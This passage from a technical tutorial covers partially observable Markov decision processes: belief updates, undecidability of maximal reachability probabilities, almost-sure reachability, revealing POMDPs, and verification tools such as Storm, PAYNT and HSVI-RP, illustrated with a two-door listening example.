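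The number of transitions grows even faster. Halving the width of the cells in six dimensions multiplies their number by 2⁶ = 64. The noise still spreads the next state over a region of about the same size, which now contains about 64 times as many cells, so the interval MDP has roughly 4,096 times as many intervals. In the cart example, halving the width only roughly halves the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, so when there are many dimensions, each further gain in precision takes much more computation.

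Refinement helps if only a few regions matter. As in the game-based loop, a program can split only the cells that affect the result at the start state and whose upper and lower bounds differ. It may need small cells only near the edges of obstacles, with large ones farther away.

If the noise acts independently along each axis, the program can also store the transitions in less memory. The probability of moving into a box-shaped cell is then the product of one probability per axis, so multiplying the lower limits gives a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper limits. With six dimensions and ten cells per axis, each pair of cell and action needs 60 intervals instead of up to a million. The program must still store and update a value for every cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension.

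## Hidden states: beliefs and what can be decided at all

A controller that follows an abstraction must know which cell the system is in, which is often impossible for a robot with a noisy camera or a doctor with an uncertain diagnosis. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the policy sees only an observation that depends on the state. The model dates from the 1960s and became common in artificial intelligence after 1998 (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, 2026). In a POMDP, Pmax is the highest probability of ever reaching the target over all policies that use only past actions and observations. Unlike in ordinary MDPs, no algorithm can compute it in general, even approximately.

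### Two doors

A POMDP has a finite set of observations in addition to its states and actions. Write P(s, a, s′, o) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ and produces the observation o. (Some definitions give each state one fixed observation instead. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, note that either form can be translated into the other in polynomial time.)

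Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and opening the wrong door is a failure. The player may listen before opening a door. Listening ends in failure with probability 0.1. Otherwise the player hears a hint, which names the right door with probability 0.85. If the goal is behind the left door, the actions work as follows:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| open left | goal |
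| open right | failure |
| listen | failure with probability 0.1, hint "left" with 0.765, hint "right" with 0.135 |

The probability of a correct hint is 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765. If the goal is behind the right door, left and right are swapped in the table. The example resembles the tiger problem, a standard benchmark in which a tiger is behind one of two doors.

### Updating a belief

A belief b is the probability distribution over hidden states given the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

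b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s, a, s′, o) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all states s, and Pr(o | b, a) is the total probability of observing o.

At the start, the player assigns probability 0.5 to each door. The probability that the goal is on the left and the player hears "left" is 0.5 · 0.765 = 0.3825. The probability that it is on the right and the player hears "left" is 0.5 · 0.135 = 0.0675. The player therefore hears "left" with probability 0.3825 + 0.0675 = 0.45. After this hint, the probability that the goal is on the left is 0.3825 / 0.45 = 0.85.

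A second "left" raises this to about 0.970 and a third to 0.995, while a "right" cancels one "left". The belief therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more hints point to one door than to the other. As the lead grows, the belief approaches certainty but never reaches it.

Two histories that end in the same belief give the same chances from then on, so the policy needs to remember only the belief. We can therefore replace the POMDP with a belief MDP, whose states are the beliefs. Action a moves from b to the updated belief for observation o with probability Pr(o | b, a). The belief MDP is fully observable because the policy can always compute the current belief. It has the same Pmax as the POMDP, but it usually has infinitely many states. In the two-door example, every lead gives a different belief.

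### Solving the example

With final target states, the Bellman equation for a belief is

V(b) = max over a of Σ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the belief after a and o. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the values at leads of 0, 1 and 2. At lead 1, the next hint agrees with the first with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 if listening does not fail, and otherwise returns the lead to 0. The equations for the first two leads are:

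- x₀ = max { 0.5, 0.9 · x₁ };
- x₁ = max { 0.85, 0.9 · (0.745 · x₂ + 0.255 · x₀) }.

At lead 2, opening the favoured door succeeds with probability 0.970. Listening again succeeds with probability at most 0.9, whatever the player does afterwards, so x₂ = 0.970. At lead 1, opening succeeds with probability 0.85 and listening with probability at most 0.9, so x₁ is at most 0.9 and x₀ is at most 0.81. These bounds limit the probability of success after listening at lead 1 to 0.9 · (0.745 · 0.970 + 0.255 · 0.81), or about 0.836. Opening is better, so x₁ = 0.85 and x₀ = 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765. The best plan is to listen once and then open the favoured door.

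If listening carried no risk, the player could wait for a lead of 2 and succeed with probability 0.970, or for a lead of 3 and succeed with probability 0.995. The hints favour the right door, so a lead of any size eventually occurs with probability 1. The supremum over all policies is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, because a player who opens a door after any finite number of hints may be wrong, and one who never opens a door never reaches the goal. Some policy is guaranteed to attain Pmax in a finite MDP, but not in the infinite belief MDP.

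### Memory, and what full observation would be worth

A policy that is memoryless in the belief MDP still needs memory in the POMDP, because it must track the belief. With free listening, a policy that uses only the latest hint succeeds with probability at most 0.85, while one that counts how many more hints point one way than the other can do better.

*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine states and five observations. The best policy that uses only the current observation reaches the target with probability 37/64, about 0.578. Taking a different action in the first step raises this to about 0.639, but requires the policy to remember whether that step is over. Pmax lies between 0.65 and 0.7, and would be 1 with full observation.

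The value of a belief b is at most Σ b(s) · x(s), where x(s) is the value of s in the fully observed model, because a policy that observes the state can ignore that information. This upper bound can be far too high. In the two-door example it is 1, since a player who knows where the goal is opens that door.

When the target is a failure, such a bound may be too pessimistic to use. Bork and colleagues compare the problem to the game Mastermind, where a player has to guess a secret code. A player who can see the code wins trivially. Likewise, an analysis of how likely an intruder is to break into a system must exclude policies that depend on information the intruder lacks.

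### Why no algorithm can compute Pmax

A question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) showed that it is undecidable whether Pmax of a POMDP exceeds a given threshold. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. A word is accepted if the automaton ends in an accepting state after reading it. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with a probability above, say, 1/2.

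A probabilistic automaton is in effect a POMDP whose observations give no information. The letters are the actions, and a policy can only follow a sequence of actions chosen in advance. If we add an action "stop" that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to failure, Pmax is the supremum of the acceptance probabilities of all words. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when some word is accepted with probability greater than 1/2, so an algorithm for computing Pmax would solve the emptiness problem.

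*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs of the result in its title, the oldest from 1969. The proof by Condon and Lipton (1989) also rules out approximation. It uses two-counter machines, programs that can raise or lower either of two counters by one and check whether it is zero. These machines are as powerful as any computer with unlimited memory, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts.

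For a given machine, the proof constructs an automaton that reads a supposed record of a halting run. The record lists the values of both counters and the current instruction after every step, with each value written as a block of that many identical letters. The automaton can check the instructions directly. It cannot compare two blocks of any length, because its memory is finite, so it uses coin flips:

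1. If the lengths of the two blocks differ by a number that is not a multiple of 12, report "different".
2. Otherwise, flip a red coin twice for each letter of the first block and an orange coin twice for each letter of the second. Flip a blue and a green coin once each for every letter of both blocks.
3. If red or orange shows only heads and neither blue nor green does, report "different". In the opposite case, report "same". In all other cases, report nothing.

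If the blocks are equally long, each coin gets the same number of flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the blocks instead have 10 and 22 letters, the red coin gets 20 flips and shows only heads with probability 2⁻²⁰. Blue and green get 32 flips each, so the probability that at least one of them shows only heads is at most 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same".

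The automaton runs this test on every pair of counter values it has to compare, adjusting for steps that change a counter by one. It classifies the record as correct if every test returns "same", and as incorrect if every test returns "different". A single reading almost never gives either result, so the word repeats the record many times. The automaton accepts the word at the first "correct" result and rejects it after ten "incorrect" results.

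If the machine halts, a true record exists, and the two verdicts on it are equally likely. The probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts before the first "correct" one is 1/1,024, so with enough repetitions the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, so "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct", and the automaton accepts any word with probability at most 0.01.

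An algorithm that approximated Pmax with an error below 0.49 could distinguish these two cases and so decide whether the machine halts. Rote shows how to move the two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as desired, so no algorithm can guarantee any fixed error below 1/2. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to achieve by always answering 0.5.

The proof works only if there is no time limit. For a run of m steps, the word must contain about 5 · 4^(m²) copies of the record, which is around 10⁶¹ for ten steps. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that value iteration can approximate discounted rewards in a POMDP to any precision, because rewards in the distant future add very little to the total.

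Emptiness can be undecidable even for small models. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs a single seven-state automaton for which emptiness is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. Viewed as a POMDP, the automaton is a fixed model, and the undecidable question is about its initial belief. The result concerns an exact threshold, which a word may exceed by a tiny amount.

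### What remains possible in every POMDP

An algorithm can still confirm that Pmax exceeds a threshold whenever it does. As k grows, the probability that a policy reaches the target within k steps approaches the probability that it ever does. Some finite plan therefore exceeds the threshold, and a search through longer and longer plans eventually finds it. By the same argument, finite memory is enough to come within any ε > 0 of Pmax. However, no algorithm can prove for every POMDP that no better policy exists.

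This matters most for safety guarantees, which need an upper bound on Pmax. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that the highest probability of avoiding a set of states forever can be approximated in every POMDP. We can therefore approximate the risk under the safest policy, although not under the most dangerous one.

### Reaching the goal with certainty

It is decidable whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, a property called almost-sure reachability. The exact probabilities in a belief do not matter for this question. The algorithm needs only the support, which is the set of states with positive probability. After action a and observation o, the new support contains every state s′ for which P(s, a, s′, o) is positive for some s in the old one. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so the search is finite:

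1. Make the target states final, and let W contain all supports.
2. For each support B in W, allow only those actions after which every possible observation leads to a support in W.
3. For each state s in B, check whether some sequence of allowed actions and possible observations leads from s to the target, updating the support at each step. If any state in B has no such sequence, remove B from W.
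4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until W stops shrinking. The answer is yes if the initial support is still in W.

One successful policy chooses at random among the actions allowed for the current support, and never leaves W. From every possible hidden state, it has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a bounded number of steps, so it succeeds with probability 1. An almost-sure policy must have zero probability of entering a removed support, because some hidden state there would have no safe route to the target.

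Step 3 has to examine each hidden state separately. Suppose the system is in state u or v and only one action is available. In u, the action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing, while in v it never changes anything. If supports were treated as ordinary states, success from {u, v} would look certain because each attempt would seem to bring a new chance of reaching the goal, but a system in v never reaches it. Belly and colleagues show that supports can be similarly misleading when the requirement concerns states that recur forever.

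In the two-door example with free listening, the initial support is {left, right}. Opening either door could lead to failure, so the only allowed action is to listen. Both hints are possible whichever door is the correct one, so listening never changes the support, and no allowed sequence of actions reaches the goal. The algorithm removes the support and returns no. This is correct because no policy reaches the goal with probability 1, even though the supremum over policies is 1.

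Almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, and this bound does not rest on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. With 20 states there are about a million supports (sets of states the process might be in), and with 40 there are about 10¹². *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for automata that observe nothing, but that even for these automata it is undecidable whether the probability of reaching the goal can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

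For requirements on infinite paths, even the almost-sure question can be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy ensures with probability 1 that the system eventually stops visiting certain states. The question becomes decidable if the policy may use only finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives an algorithm for this case whose running time is exponential in the number of states.

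### Revealing POMDPs

The undecidability proof needs a policy that can stay uncertain about the current state for as long as the record requires. Interrupting this uncertainty can restore decidability. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study models in which, each time the system enters a state, there is a positive probability that the observation reveals that state. The exact condition is that whenever action a can lead from s to s′, that transition can produce an observation that occurs only when the new state is s′. Checking this takes polynomial time because each transition can be checked separately.

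In a revealing POMDP, an algorithm can approximate Pmax to any given error in exponential time. Such a POMDP always has an optimal policy, so Pmax is 1 only if some policy reaches the target with probability 1.

Call an action reliable if the expected value of the next belief equals the value of the current one. Every belief has such an action, but a policy that always picks the same one may go round in circles, like the traveller who keeps choosing "back". A policy that picks at random among the reliable actions avoids this. Let n be the number of states, m the number of actions and δ the smallest positive transition probability. Within n + 2 steps, an observation reveals that the system has reached the target or a state of value 0 with probability at least

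q = δ² · (δ/m)ⁿ.

After k such blocks of steps, the probability that this has not happened is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, so for any permitted error, some finite horizon is enough. To compute the value for that horizon, the algorithm places a grid over the beliefs, applies the Bellman update at each grid point, and rounds each new belief to a nearby grid point. The grid is fine enough to keep the total rounding error small.

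The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. With four states, three actions, δ = 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives a horizon of more than two billion steps. Asadi and colleagues leave the practical use of their algorithm to future work.

The two-door example is not revealing, because both hints can occur with either door. Belly and colleagues describe a revealing version of the tiger problem, in which listening occasionally produces an unmistakable signal. If the player could listen without penalty and each attempt had a 0.01 chance of revealing the right door, the player could wait for that signal, on average 100 attempts, and then reach the goal with probability 1. The support algorithm finds this policy because {left, right} can now become {left} or {right}.

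Some real sensors meet the condition, though a sensor that always leaves some doubt does not. In *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) model sensors that report either the exact value or nothing, as when a communication channel loses messages. They also prove that approximating the best long-run average reward in revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm turns this into a reachability problem by letting the policy end the process whenever an observation reveals the state. The process then reaches the target with a probability equal to the best long-run average reward the policy could have secured from that state.

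Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the state becomes known infinitely often with probability 1. Even in these models, some almost-sure questions about infinite paths are undecidable, because there is no limit on how long a probabilistic automaton can run between two revelations.

A revealing model can also help analyse a POMDP that does not satisfy the condition. Belly and colleagues add a small probability of announcing the state after every step. The extra information can only help the policy, so if no policy in the changed model satisfies a requirement with certainty, none does in the original. The test is more precise than assuming full observation, but it takes exponential rather than polynomial time. They suggest trying the fully observed model first.

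### Other restrictions that help

Fijalkow and colleagues show that approximation becomes possible again under a different condition. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Steps may still be random, but once the player knows the state, they will always know it, and the number of states they consider possible never grows. In the two-door example, which does satisfy this condition, the goal stays behind the same door while the player listens.

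The class also includes systems that follow one of several known MDPs, where the policy sees the state but not which MDP applies. One example is a robot that may be carrying a light or a heavy load, if the prior probability of each is known.

The algorithm for this class explores the belief MDP from the initial belief and keeps a lower and an upper bound on Pmax. The difficult cases are end components made of supports, where a policy can remain forever without the set of possible states getting smaller. In some of these, the observations have different probabilities in different hidden states, so staying long enough can bring the belief arbitrarily close to certainty. In the others, staying gives no further information, and only finitely many beliefs can occur. The algorithm treats the two cases separately, which ensures that the bounds meet. Its running time can be triply exponential in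 the size of the model.

A restriction can also make approximation possible but leave exact comparison undecidable. *When is Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (2018) shows this for automata in which the number of accepting runs on a word grows at most polynomially with its length. An algorithm can tell acceptance probabilities clearly above the threshold from those clearly below it, but it is undecidable whether any word's acceptance probability exceeds the threshold, even if the number of runs grows only linearly. For POMDPs outside the restricted classes, PRISM and Storm can still compute correct lower and upper bounds on Pmax, but the bounds are not guaranteed to converge.

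## Computing bounds when states are hidden

No algorithm can approximate Pmax to a given error in every POMDP, but tools can compute upper and lower bounds on it. Giving the policy more information than it has yields an upper bound, and evaluating any actual policy yields a lower bound. On many models, the two bounds are equal or nearly equal.

### Unrolling the belief MDP

The belief MDP is usually infinite, so a program builds only part of it:

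1. Start from the initial belief and compute all successor beliefs up to a chosen depth.
2. Cut off each belief b at the edge. Let it lead to the goal with probability Σ b(s) · x(s), where x(s) is the value of s in the fully observed model, and otherwise to failure.
3. Solve the resulting finite MDP. Its Pmax is an upper bound on the true one.

In the two-door example, a player who sees the state always wins, so every belief at the edge gets the value 1:

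| Depth | Upper bound at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.765 |

At depth one, the player has to survive only one attempt to listen, which has probability 0.9. At depth two, the player has to survive two attempts. At depth three, a player with a lead of 2 does better by opening the favoured door, which is worth 0.970, than by listening again, which is worth 0.9. Listening at lead 1 is then worth 0.9 · (0.745 · 0.970 + 0.255 · 0.9) = 0.857, and the start is worth 0.9 · 0.857 = 0.771. At depth four, listening at lead 1 is worth 0.836, so opening the door is better, and the bound reaches the exact value.

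A program that recognises repeated beliefs finishes sooner. Two opposite hints lead back to the initial belief, so the program only has to explore that belief and the two with a lead of 1. Even if every belief with a lead of 2 counts as a win, listening at lead 1 is worth at most 0.9 · (0.745 + 0.255 · 0.765) = 0.846, which is less than 0.85.

Using a tighter bound at the edge of the unrolling also helps. Fijalkow and colleagues describe the fast informed bound, which is the value for a player who learns each state one step late. In the example, this bound is 0.9 at leads of 0 and 1, which saves one level of unrolling.

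The number of beliefs can grow rapidly with depth. Four actions and five observations can produce 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, beliefs after ten steps. In some models, no depth gives a tight upper bound. Suppose listening is safe but gives hints only about tomorrow's weather. Pmax is then 0.5, because the player never learns anything about the doors. Each hint still changes the belief about the weather, so new beliefs keep appearing. In the unrolled model, the player can listen until the belief reaches the edge, where the cut-off value is 1, so the upper bound stays at 1 at every depth.

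### Interpolating on a grid of beliefs

A second method keeps the model finite by choosing a finite set of beliefs, called the grid, and expressing every other belief as a weighted average of grid points. It relies on the value being convex, meaning that the value of a weighted average of beliefs is at most the weighted average of their values. For a fixed plan, the probability of success is Σ b(s) · p(s), where p(s) is the plan's probability of success from state s. This is linear in the belief b. The value is convex because it is the supremum of these linear functions over all plans.

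Let the belief be the probability that the goal is on the left, and take the grid 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 and 1 the player knows the right door, so the value is 1. After one hint for the left door, the belief is 0.85 = 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 1. Writing x for the bound at 0.5, we get

x = 0.9 · (0.3x + 0.7), so x = 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.863.

The calculation assumes that someone reveals the right door to the player with probability 0.7 and otherwise resets the player's belief to 0.5. This extra information can only help the player, so the result is an upper bound.

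Adding 0.15 and 0.85 to the grid gives the exact value, 0.765. The bound depends on where the points are as well as how many there are. A regular grid of five points, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, gives a looser bound of 0.804. A grid also solves the weather example if it includes the two beliefs in which the weather is certain and the doors are equally likely. Every reachable belief is an average of these two, and listening does not change either of them, so the bound falls to 0.5.

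Regular grids grow quickly with the number of states that share an observation. For ten such states, a grid has 715 points if all probabilities are multiples of 1/4, and 293,930 if they are multiples of 1/12.

### A loop that refines the grid

Bork and colleagues combined grids with cut-offs in Storm, so that the program builds only the grid points it needs:

1. Start with a coarse grid, by default with multiples of 1/3.
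2. Explore the grid beliefs from the start, nearest first. Cut off a belief if its upper and lower bounds are already close. After the first round, also cut off beliefs that no nearly optimal policy from the previous round reaches, and limit how many beliefs the program explores.
3. Solve the finite MDP to get a new upper bound.
4. Double the resolution for observations whose beliefs lie far from their grid neighbours, and return to step 2.

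The lower bounds in step 2 come from guessing some simple policies and evaluating them. The loop can stop at any time, for example when the upper bound on a failure probability falls below the permitted limit.

One benchmark is a 4×4 grid world with 17 states, in which a robot does not know where it starts and each move fails with probability 0.1. PRISM's older grid method bounded Pmax between 0.21 and 1 when the probabilities in the grid's beliefs were multiples of 1/4, and ran out of memory when they were multiples of 1/12. The refinement loop lowered the upper bound to 0.94, and unrolling without a grid gave a lower bound of 0.93. On a model with 208 states in which a robot has to refuel on its way, the loop found the exact value, 0.67, within a minute.

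Using a grid can also give a worse result than solving the belief MDP directly. One model, of a protocol in which six participants want to keep a secret, has about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs. Storm solved this finite belief MDP exactly in 8.5 seconds and found a Pmax of 0.2. With up to half an hour, the grid loop only brought the upper bound down to 0.94, because interpolation in effect reveals information that the protocol is designed to hide. Bork and colleagues conclude that a POMDP's size indicates very little about how hard it is to verify.

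### Cutting off with a policy that already exists

Unrolling also gives lower bounds if the values at the edge are lower bounds themselves. The program needs some policy to follow from the edge onwards, and it evaluates that policy once for all hidden states. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, allow any finite-state controller for this purpose. Let p(s, n) be the probability that the controller reaches the target from state s when its memory is in state n. The value at the edge is then

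max over n of Σ b(s) · p(s, n).

In the two-door example, consider a controller with two memory states, one that always opens the left door and one that always opens the right. Used from the start, it succeeds with probability 0.5, but after one hint the better of its two memory states succeeds with probability 0.85. Unrolling to depth one therefore gives a lower bound of 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765, which already equals Pmax.

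The combined policy is again a finite-state controller. Each explored belief becomes a memory state, and when the system leaves the explored beliefs, the policy switches to the old controller in its best memory state.

Better cut-off values can improve the result more than further exploration. In a benchmark with about 13,000 states, a drone must reach its destination on an 8×8 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle that it sees only when the obstacle is nearby. With its own cut-offs, Storm obtained a success probability of 0.6 after 3 seconds and 0.68 after 101 seconds. With cut-offs based on a controller from another tool, it reached 0.96 in 3 seconds. That controller achieved 0.9 on its own and took 28 seconds to find.

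### Fixing the size of the controller

Another approach searches for a controller without computing beliefs. A controller with k memory states chooses an action based on its memory state and the current observation, then updates its memory. Applying it to a POMDP with n states produces a Markov chain with at most n · k states, which a model checker can solve exactly. For fixed k, finding the best controller means choosing the parameters of this Markov chain.

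Suppose the player listens first. After each hint, the player opens the door it names with probability q and otherwise listens again. The probability f of success after a hint, averaged over correct and wrong hints, satisfies f = 0.85q + 0.9 · (1 − q) · f. The probability from the start is 0.9f, or

0.765q / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This is 0.695 for q = 0.5 and reaches its maximum, 0.765, at q = 1. In general, the result is a quotient of two polynomials in the parameters.

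In a fully observed MDP, each state has its own parameters, so a policy can be improved one state at a time. When states are hidden, those with the same observation share parameters, and a change that helps in one can hurt in another. This makes finding the best parameters NP-hard, even for controllers without memory. The proof encodes a logical formula as a partially observed MDP. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its variables to have the right truth value. The system picks a clause at random, and the controller sees the clause's variables one after another and sets each to true or false. The system reaches the goal as soon as one choice satisfies the clause, and fails if none does. The controller doesn't see which clause was picked, so if it is deterministic and has no memory, it must give each variable the same value in every clause. It then reaches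 the goal with probability 1 exactly when these values satisfy the whole formula.

Checking a given controller takes polynomial time, so for deterministic controllers of this kind the problem is NP-complete. With randomised controllers, the problem becomes deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution. That is decidable, unlike the problem without a limit on memory, but it is still NP-hard.

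The number of deterministic controllers also grows rapidly with the number of memory states, k. The two-door example has three actions and three relevant observations (the start and the two hints). If the memory update depends only on the current memory state and observation, there are (3k)³ᵏ controllers, which is 27 for one memory state, 46,656 for two and about 387 million for three. With free listening, a player needs three memory states just to wait for a lead of 2.

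### Discarding whole families of controllers

PAYNT, a tool for this kind of search, can rule out a family of controllers without testing each one. It merges the family into one MDP, in which a policy can take the action of a different member at every step. Pmax of this MDP is therefore at least as high as the value of any member. If Pmax does not exceed the value of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family. Otherwise it splits the family and examines the parts.

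For the 27 controllers with one memory state, the search can go as follows:

| Choices fixed so far | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| start: open either door | 0.5 |
| start: listen | 0.9 |
| start: listen; hint "left": open right | 0.518 |
| start: listen; hint "left": listen | 0.729 |
| start: listen; hint "left": open left | 0.833 |
| the same, and hint "right": open left | 0.45 |
| the same, and hint "right": listen | 0.442 |
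| the same, and hint "right": open right | 0.765 |

With no choices fixed, the merged MDP allows opening the left door when the goal is on the left and the right door when it is on the right. Each choice the search fixes removes some of this freedom. The last row describes a single controller whose value exceeds every remaining bound, so ten computations prove that it is the best of the 27 controllers.

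Andriushchenko and colleagues report a POMDP for which PAYNT found the best controller with three memory states after 105 such computations. It needed 440 more to prove that none of the roughly 20 billion candidates was better. Such a proof covers only controllers with the same number of memory states, so it gives no upper bound on Pmax. This is a serious limitation when the target is a failure, because an attacker may have more memory than those controllers.

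PAYNT keeps the families manageable in two ways. It can give more memory to some observations than to others, since a controller needs no memory when the observation identifies the state exactly. It can also let the memory update depend on the next observation as well as the current one. Controllers then need fewer memory states, but the search usually becomes much slower.

### Alternating between beliefs and controllers

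PAYNT performs poorly when a good policy needs a lot of memory, and belief exploration performs poorly when the beliefs never repeat. SAYNT, which Andriushchenko and colleagues built, alternates between the two methods, by default running PAYNT's controller search for 60 seconds and then Storm's belief exploration for 10 seconds. Storm gets its cut-off values from PAYNT's controllers. PAYNT first searches controllers that use only the actions Storm's policy uses for each observation, and gives an observation more memory if that policy used several different actions there.

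For the POMDP with 20 billion candidates, a policy from belief exploration cut the number of computations to about a tenth. Across the benchmarks, SAYNT used a third to a quarter of Storm's memory. These are the lower bounds each tool found within 15 minutes:

| Model | States | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 4×4 grid | 1,226 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Drone, 8×8 grid | about 13,000 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
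| Refuelling, 8×8 grid | 470 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Refuelling, 20×20 grid | 6,834 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

For the largest refuelling model, the best upper bound listed was 0.99, so the result of 0.24 could be close to optimal or far from it.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) takes another approach to searching for controllers, coupling a logical solver with a probabilistic model checker. The resulting tool is competitive with PAYNT, and each solves problems that the other does not. The benchmarks include models with over a million states.

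*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn a controller from a sampling-based planner. Such planners scale well but offer no guarantee before the system runs. The program queries the planner for its action after various histories and builds a small controller that chooses the same actions. Storm then computes the probability that the controller avoids all bad states forever. If this is too low, the program looks for a history on which the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses it to correct the controller. The guarantee comes entirely from Storm, so a poor planner can waste time but cannot cause a wrong result. The procedure is certain to finish if the planner's own policy is safe enough and some finite-state controller can represent it. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*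 (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts controllers from recurrent neural networks.

### Searching where the bounds disagree

Heuristic search keeps both bounds and uses them to decide which beliefs to explore. For the lower bound, it stores each plan as a list of success probabilities, one per hidden state. "Open left" has the list (1, 0), and "listen once, then follow the hint" has (0.765, 0.765). The lower bound at any belief is the highest average among the stored lists, weighted by that belief, so a plan found at one belief can raise the bound at many others. For the upper bound, the search chooses a set of beliefs, stores a value for each, and interpolates between them, as on a grid.

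Heuristic search value iteration, a standard method for discounted rewards, explores beliefs much as partial exploration methods explore the states of an MDP. At each step, a trial takes the action with the highest upper bound. It then follows the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, weighted by its probability, instead of drawing one at random. The trial stops at step t if the gap is at most ε · γ⁻ᵗ, and both bounds are then updated along its path.

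The permitted gap grows with t because discounting makes later errors matter less. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and values between 0 and 1, the permitted gap exceeds 1 after 90 steps, so no trial can be longer than that. The bounds at the start eventually come within ε of each other.

### What goes wrong without discounting

Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* why this guarantee does not carry over to Pmax. With a discount factor below 1, the upper bound is no longer valid. In the two-door example, listening and then opening a door takes two steps, so γ = 0.95 turns 0.765 into 0.95² · 0.765 = 0.690. The search would return an upper bound close to 0.690, although this policy reaches the goal with probability 0.765.

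They tested this with SARSOP, a solver for discounted POMDPs, on a 20×20 grid world with obstacles and on a 6×6 refuelling model. The last row gives the undiscounted result of their own method:

| Discount factor | Grid world, 401 states | Refuelling, 208 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.155 to 0.212 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
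| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| none | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.672 |

No single discount factor works for both models. A factor of 0.99999 is almost right for the grid world, but it leaves the refuelling model nearly unsolved after 15 minutes.

With γ = 1, the permitted gap no longer grows, so a trial may never end. End components also keep upper bounds too high, as in ordinary MDPs. For example, if listening is safe but the hints are random noise, listening leaves the belief unchanged. The upper bound at that belief stays at 1 although Pmax is 0.5, so the search keeps choosing to listen.

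### A sound version of the search

Ho and colleagues' method, HSVI-RP, makes four changes:

- It merges equal beliefs, so the explored part of the belief MDP is a graph instead of a tree.
- It limits the length of a trial, at first to 200 steps, and raises the limit when the bounds stop improving.
- It favours actions and observations that it has rarely tried, and avoids beliefs already visited in the same trial.
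- After every ten trials, it recomputes the upper bounds of all explored beliefs together.

The last change removes the false upper bounds. The program fixes the upper bounds at the edge of the graph, resets all other upper estimates to their lower bounds, and runs value iteration. The estimates then approach the least solution of the Bellman equations. In the example with noisy hints, the estimate restarts at 0.5, the value of opening a door. Listening does not change this value, so the upper bound drops from 1 to 0.5.

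Both bounds are correct at every stage, provided this inner value iteration does not stop too early. The lower bound converges to Pmax if some optimal policy needs only finite memory and the search considers every action, though the experiments restricted the actions to save time. The upper bound has no such guarantee. It converges if, for instance, the belief MDP is finite, but not if lowering it would require infinitely many beliefs, as in the weather example.

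Ho and colleagues compared HSVI-RP with other tools, with a limit of two hours. The last column gives the upper bound from Bork and colleagues' method:

| Model | States | HSVI-RP | Time | SAYNT, lower bound | Time | Grid method, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 20×20 | 401 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 s | 0.667 | 1,986 s | 1.0 |
| Refuelling, 8×8 | 470 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 s | 0.445 | 91 s | 0.509 |
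| Refuelling, 20×20 | 6,834 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 s | 0.204 | 937 s | 0.999 |
| Rock collection | 6,553 | 0.75 | 2.8 s | 0.75 | 5.6 s | 0.75 |
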